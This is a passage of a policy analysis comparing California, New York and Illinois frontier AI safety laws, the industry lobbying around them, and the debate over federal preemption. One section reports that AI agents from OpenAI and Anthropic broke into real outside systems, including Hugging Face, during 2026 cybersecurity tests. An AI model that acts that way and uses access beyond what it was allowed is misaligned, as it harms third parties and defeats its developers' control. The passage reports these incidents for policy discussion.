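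Supporters of SB 1047 made accusations of their own. Hendrycks said venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill whatever it contained. After the veto, Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry" in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), which her group issued with the bill's other two sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice.

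Lovely charged that Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist, published an op-ed in Fortune against the bill without disclosing that a16z had invested in her company. Li's argument could still be right, but readers would have taken her for an independent academic, and Pelosi and other members of Congress relied on her authority.

### Whether the harms are theoretical

The signers of the August 2024 veto letter cited a ScienceDaily news item for their claim that language models pose no existential threat. The item described a study by Sheng Lu and colleagues at the University of Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt, *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024). Earlier researchers had noticed that large models could do some tasks that smaller ones could not, although nobody had trained them for those tasks. Some people feared that dangerous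 skills might appear just as unpredictably.

Lu and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to see whether these abilities were new. They concluded that the models relied on memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). The largest models they tested were the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They did not test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid. Iryna Gurevych, one of the study's leaders, said when it came out that the results did not mean AI was no threat at all. The study therefore gives little support to the letter's claim that the harms in SB 1047 were "entirely theoretical."

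Gandhi overstated the opposite case when he wrote that critical harms were "no longer purely hypothetical." He cited practical help that AI systems had given with acquiring biological weapons and a study in which researchers modified GPT-4 to do rudimentary hacking of websites. These were warning signs about what models could do, but neither came close to the bill's definition of critical harm. The signers were right in 2024 that nobody had used a foundation model to cause mass casualties.

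Evidence that AI models have dangerous abilities has grown since then, and some of it comes from the companies. While promoting SB 53 in 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's office pointed out that developers including OpenAI and Anthropic were reporting worrying jumps in capability across several kinds of threat.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into outside computer systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined one case, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also entered real systems during tests.

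These break-ins refute Chamber of Progress's 2024 claim that computer models "spun out of control" had no basis in reality. They were far from mass-casualty events, however, and do not establish the "plausibly existential" risk that the signers of the September 2026 letter saw in them. Wiener's bill had anticipated this kind of event. Its June 2024 text required developers to report within 72 hours a model that acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

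### The burden on startups

Chamber of Progress argued that SB 1047 discriminated against startups, and Wiener replied that it did not cover them. Whether it covered them depends on how "startup" is defined. The table applies the bill's thresholds to five hypothetical companies.

| Company | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds an app on another company's model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
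| Trains its own model with 10^25 operations | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Spends $60 million on a training run above 10^26 operations; revenue of $20 million | Not covered | Lighter duties | Not covered |
| Spends $150 million on a training run above 10^26 operations; revenue of $20 million | Fully covered | Lighter duties | Not covered |
| Spends $150 million on a training run above 10^26 operations; revenue of $2 billion | Fully covered | Fully covered | Fully covered |

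The great majority of startups are like the first two companies. The fourth is a startup by venture capital standards, so Wiener was wrong to say flatly that the bill did not apply to startups. a16z replied that many AI startups had raised well over $100 million, but that does not show that the bill would have covered them. The bill's test was the cost of the computing used to train a single model, and startups also spend money on staff, offices and serving customers.

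SB 1047 would also have covered fewer companies over time if the threshold of 10^26 operations had stayed the same. It would have applied only to developers that met both the computing threshold and a minimum training cost, and computing gets cheaper. If the price halved, a training run that had cost $120 million would cost $60 million and fall outside the bill. SB 53 has no minimum cost for its lighter duties, which are mainly reporting requirements, so falling prices will bring smaller companies under the law.

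The better argument about startups is that the bill would harm them indirectly. In *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, Brice (2024) reports Li's warning that it would harm smaller developers "already at a disadvantage" to the technology giants. Many smaller developers build on open models from large companies such as Meta. If Meta were held responsible for what others did with its models, it might stop releasing them, which would hurt startups that the bill did not mention.

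Calvin replied that the bill did not cover any existing model, including Meta's largest Llama model, which by the best estimates he had seen cost well under $100 million to train. Startups could keep using these models, he said, and the best uncovered ones would keep improving as computing got cheaper. That was a good answer for 2024, but it left open whether Meta would have released later models that crossed the threshold.

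Neither side offered much evidence on cost. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) concluded that the requirements were "not onerous" and would not create exorbitant costs for startups training large models. Its staff reasoned that developers already claimed to follow similar procedures. Gandhi called the estimated compliance cost relatively low but gave no figure. For scale, a $2 million safety program would add 2 percent to the computing bill of a model at the $100 million threshold.

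SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, so companies have had less than a year to learn what it costs them. Industry groups have since shifted their criticism to audits, which SB 53 does not require. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) told Illinois legislators on behalf of NetChoice that the bill's mandatory outside audits created an "impossible compliance obligation." That forecast about a proposed rule is little evidence of what it costs to publish safety policies in California.

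### Liability for other people's misuse

The industry's best argument is that a developer often cannot tell a harmful request from a harmless one. Chamber of Progress illustrated this on its campaign page with an example from Dean Ball, then a fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. In it, a hacker who writes poor English asks a chatbot for a professional-sounding email from the IT director of a water treatment plant. The hacker writes all the malicious code and uses the email to steal passwords. A security trainer might ask for the same email to teach staff how to spot fraud. Ball compared blaming the developer to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers drove a Mustang.

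The example is good, but SB 1047 would probably not have covered it. The version before the Senate in April 2024 counted a capability as hazardous only if it made a catastrophe significantly easier to cause than it would be without the model, and plenty of people and programs can write a polite email. Judging intent is still difficult, especially for developers of open models, who cannot watch what users do. Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, whom Chamber of Progress also quoted, warned that these developers would be liable indefinitely for hostile retraining of their models.

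Calvin gave a better example for the supporters' side. In it, Meta tests a future Llama model and finds that it can easily discover unknown flaws in critical infrastructure and exploit them. Meta trains the model to refuse such requests and releases it, knowing that anyone can remove the safeguard cheaply. Someone does, and causes a catastrophe. Calvin did not think Meta should be able to disclaim all responsibility for a result it could easily foresee.

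He stressed that the bill required only reasonable care and did not impose strict liability, which would make a developer pay for harm no matter how careful it had been. Gandhi added that under the bill, a company that spent more than $10 million retraining someone else's model would become responsible for it. This provision relieved the original developer of responsibility for the most expensive modifications, but not for cheap ones like the one in Calvin's example.

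Wiener argued that the bill added little to existing liability, because anyone harmed by a model can already sue its developer for negligence. But they may lose, since courts are often reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's crime. Wiener also understated the state's powers when he wrote that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe. According to the Assembly committee's analysis two weeks earlier, an imminent threat to public safety would be enough.

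On balance, the supporters' argument was stronger for dangers that a developer's own tests reveal, while the industry's was stronger for ordinary uses that turn out badly. A law could separate the two by basing the developer's duty on what it knew or should have found. SB 1047 tried to do this by requiring reasonable care, but developers would have had to wait for court rulings to know exactly what that meant.

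The industry's alternative, punishing people who misuse AI, would not have applied to the 2026 break-ins. The developers were running the tests themselves, and no outsider had misused the models. Rules on how developers test and contain their models could have applied.

State legislators have nevertheless moved away from liability. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act rely mostly on disclosure, and amendments to the Illinois bill made clear that it creates no civil liability, according to Capitol News Illinois. In Congress, a House Democrat has proposed a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, Law360 reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

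## SB 53, federal preemption and the differences among industry groups

SB 53 divided the groups that had fought SB 1047. By September 2025 TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce were bargaining over its wording, while Chamber of Progress still opposed the whole bill.

### The contest over SB 53

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recorded groups' positions on SB 53 for a hearing on September 11. Chamber of Progress, Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association were among those that opposed the bill outright. CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber took the position "oppose unless amended." NetChoice and a16z were on neither list. Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill. The Secure AI Project, a nonprofit, filled the role that the Center for AI Safety's Action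 Fund had held on SB 1047. Anthropic supported SB 53, writing that it would prefer federal rules but that AI was advancing too fast to wait for them.

Wiener had already made many concessions. Besides cutting the penalties and the whistleblower protections, he dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million. Amendments also removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the bill covered, excused false statements made in good faith, and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to events that had caused harm. The last changes appeared only days before the hearing, and the committee's staff warned that some groups might not have updated their positions.

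The California Chamber, CCIA and TechNet thanked Wiener for the amendments in a joint letter and asked for more.

| What the three groups wanted | What the bill provided |
|---|---|
| Duties that depend on a model's risk, whatever the developer's size | Full duties above $500 million in revenue; lighter duties for other frontier developers |
| No responsibility for models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified | No explicit exclusion |
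| Less frequent reports to the state on risks from models used internally | A summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chose |
| No need to justify redactions | Developers could redact trade secrets and security details but had to give reasons |
| Reliance on existing whistleblower law | New protections for employees who work on critical safety risks |
| More flexibility in the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents | Developers could amend a report later |
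| At least 60 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty | No grace period; fines of up to $1 million, depending on severity |

The bill already addressed some of these complaints, at least in part. The groups objected to a $1 million fine "for a possible paperwork error," but that was the maximum, and the fine for a minor error would presumably be smaller. Newsom's working group had found that many existing whistleblower laws protect only people who report violations of the law. An employee who reported that a company had broken its own safety policy, but no law, might therefore have had no protection.

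The request to ignore company size matched the California Chamber's 2024 argument that small models could be dangerous too. The three groups cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and the working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on the developer. Their argument was reasonable, since a model's danger does not depend on its maker's revenue. But the change would have put heavier duties on the small developers that other opponents of these bills said they were protecting.

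Chamber of Progress's reasons are less clear. The committee quoted the joint letter at length but nothing from Chamber of Progress. In August 2025 Kouri Marshall, the group's director of state government relations, said in Bloomberg Government that lawmakers "should be inviting innovation, not driving it away from the state," an objection that could apply to almost any AI bill. The group's earlier letters suggest a more specific reason. It had told Newsom that no amendment could save SB 1047 because the bill regulated how companies develop models, and SB 53 still did this to some extent. If the group still held that view, it had little reason to bargain over deadlines.

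The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 votes to 7 the day after the hearing (California Legislature, 2025). CCIA then joined Chamber of Progress in calling for a veto (Lima-Strong, 2025), although the two groups had taken different formal positions on the bill. A coalition supporting the bill reminded Newsom, in a letter that Encode (2025) published on September 24, that policymakers had failed to act when social media was new.

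Some companies were friendlier to the law than the associations they fund. Meta, a CCIA member, called it "a positive step." OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created a path toward "harmonization with the federal government." OpenAI may have been referring to a clause that lets the state's emergency office accept compliance with a federal rule at least as strict.

The venture capital firm a16z and a group it backs also criticized SB 53 more mildly than Chamber of Progress did. Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, told reporters that the law had "some thoughtful provisions" for startups but wrongly regulated how companies develop the technology. The a16z-backed American Innovators Network, in *"Little Tech" Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025), supported the bill's aim of transparency but feared that 50 states would each write their own rules.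 a16z also funds Chamber of Progress, so the groups it funds evidently do not all take the same position.

### The campaign for federal preemption

While SB 53 was moving through the legislature, much of the industry was asking Congress to override state AI laws altogether. A federal budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on states making or enforcing such laws, but the Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025.

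The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* has 41 entries, including a16z, the American Innovators Network, NetChoice, TechNet, Google and Meta, but not Chamber of Progress or CCIA. The list is undated and doesn't identify a proposal, but it probably concerns the moratorium. One entry is "Nearly 200 state and local Chambers of Commerce," and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) sent senators a letter supporting the moratorium that many local chambers also signed.

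Neither group appears on the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* either. The list also covers the SANDBOX Act, a bill by Texas Republican Senator Ted Cruz that would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules.

CCIA's absence does not mean that it opposed preemption. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). More than 90 percent of the estimated saving therefore depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much that costs the economy.

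Chamber of Progress's view of the moratorium is unclear. Google and a16z, two of its partners, were on the list, so not all its funders shared any reluctance it had. Its position on the two later federal measures, an executive order and a draft bill, is also unclear. In November 2026 it asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards, but such standards can either replace state laws or leave states free to go further. Encode's interest was more obvious, because the moratorium threatened SB 53, the bill it was sponsoring.

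After the Senate vote, supporters of preemption tried again through the annual defense bill, but Congress took the language out. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that assigned a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Linda Moore, who runs TechNet, called the order "an important step" and asked Congress to follow it with a strong federal standard.

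Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a bipartisan letter against that provision, MacKenzie wrote in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*.

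In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, limited to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, audits or incident reporting, but states would keep their powers over consumer protection and children's safety. In return, licensed outside organizations would assess the largest developers, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favors stronger safety rules, said the bill was better than the draft but needed "critical changes" (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

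On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a new version with "floor preemption," under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. That would be a large setback for an industry that wanted a single set of national rules. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month.

### State laws or one national standard

The industry's main argument for preemption is the cost of complying with many different laws. At a panel on December 1, 2026, Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, gave the example from online safety that some laws require companies to check users' ages while others restrict the personal data they could use to do it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that Schruers thought small businesses would suffer most and some services might leave states where compliance was too difficult.

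R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), sent to Congress in January, also argued for preemption on democratic grounds. It said that because AI products cross state lines, a few large states can in effect set rules for the whole country, although most Americans cannot vote there. The letter asked for a temporary override while Congress wrote a lasting law.

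Opponents doubt that Congress would write one. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), civil society groups agreed that some of the draft was worth passing, including its transparency rules for the largest developers. But they saw no reason to accept a ban on state regulation in exchange, since Congress could pass those parts without it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, objected even to a three-year limit. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at the December panel.

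Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, proposed a compromise at the same event. Congress would match the strongest state protections, and courts would set aside a state law only where it directly conflicted with the federal one. This would resolve the conflict in Schruers' example if one of the rules were federal, but it would not help a company facing 50 different but compatible reporting forms.

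The patchwork argument is stronger for AI in general than for frontier models. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, but these covered AI of every kind. Only California, New York and Illinois have passed major frontier safety laws, and New York largely copied California's. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring concluded that the three states had created "essentially a national framework" without Congress.

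A federal law makes the most sense for catastrophic risk. Fiefia said that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave deepfakes, fraud and children's safety to the states. He nevertheless plans to bring back a Utah bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. These positions are consistent only if states should act until Congress does, which is also how Anthropic justified supporting SB 53.

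Schruers said that the goal was a harmonized national approach, not preemption "for its own sake." Under a federal floor, a company could still face stricter rules in some states, so CCIA would get only part of what it wants.

### Ties to Democrats and to a16z

Chamber of Progress's ties to Democrats could explain why it is missing from the Senate lists. Republicans controlled the Senate, and the first list includes Trump's commerce secretary, his AI adviser David Sacks, Americans for Tax Reform and the Club for Growth. A group that depends on access to Democratic governors and legislators might not want its name on the same list.

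There are several reasons to doubt this. CCIA, which has no party label, is also missing. Chamber of Progress asked the Trump administration for help in the copyright cases of October 2025, so it does not avoid Republicans on principle. Preemption is not a purely Republican cause, either. Trahan helped write the 2026 bills, three of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors are Democrats, and Republicans voted almost unanimously to remove the moratorium.

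These ties did not make Chamber of Progress more sympathetic to SB 53 either. A Democrat wrote the bill and a Democratic legislature passed it, yet Chamber of Progress took a harder line at the committee stage than TechNet, which calls itself bipartisan. Its ties may affect whom it appears with in public, but there is little sign that they have softened its views on AI safety laws.

Its clearest link to Leading the Future, the super PAC, is a16z, which funds both. A shared funder is not evidence that they coordinate.

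### Illinois and independent audits

In 2026, Chamber of Progress, CCIA and NetChoice again took the same side, opposing Illinois's SB 315, which the AI startups OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. SB 315 resembles the California and New York laws but adds a requirement that large frontier developers hire independent auditors.

On the morning of the House vote in late May, Chamber of Progress wrote to legislators asking them to oppose the bill. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, said it would "force companies to expose sensitive systems to untested auditors," according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. He also called it "all liability and no standards." That was an exaggeration. Amendments had made clear that the bill created no civil liability, though the state can seek civil penalties.

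NetChoice was somewhat more flexible at first. In May testimony, NetChoice (2026) asked legislators to reject the bill or "at the very least" remove the audits. The audits stayed, and in June NetChoice wrote to Governor JB Pritzker asking him to veto the bill. It argued that companies could not hire auditors to apply standards that nobody had written, and would risk penalties of up to $3 million for failing to do so.

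The American Innovators Network had two further complaints. Its executive director, Jeremy Kudon, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers, WTTW reported in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. But the audits apply only to large frontier developers, so very few startups would have to pay for one. His second complaint, which was stronger, was that Illinois had broken with a plan for three states to follow the same framework in the first year of frontier legislation. Companies that had accepted California's law as a national model could no longer assume that other states wouldn't go further.

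*Show Your Work*, a paper from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called the case against audits weak. The audit requirement doesn't begin until 2028, which gives companies and auditors time to prepare, and the law should encourage people to develop methods and standards. The auditors' task is also narrower than NetChoice implied. They check whether a company follows its own published safety framework, so they can work from that document even without an industry standard. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project expects the big accounting firms to do the audits, perhaps alongside specialist groups such as METR.

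Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026. Its narrow audit task could let a company with a weak framework pass, and it leaves open who chooses the auditor. Utah lawmakers, who are deciding whether to require audits, are also asking how an auditor can stay independent of the company that picks and pays it. Schruers told the December panel that legislators should first decide what an audit measures, and suggested using standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. His position leaves more room for agreement than the call to remove audits entirely.
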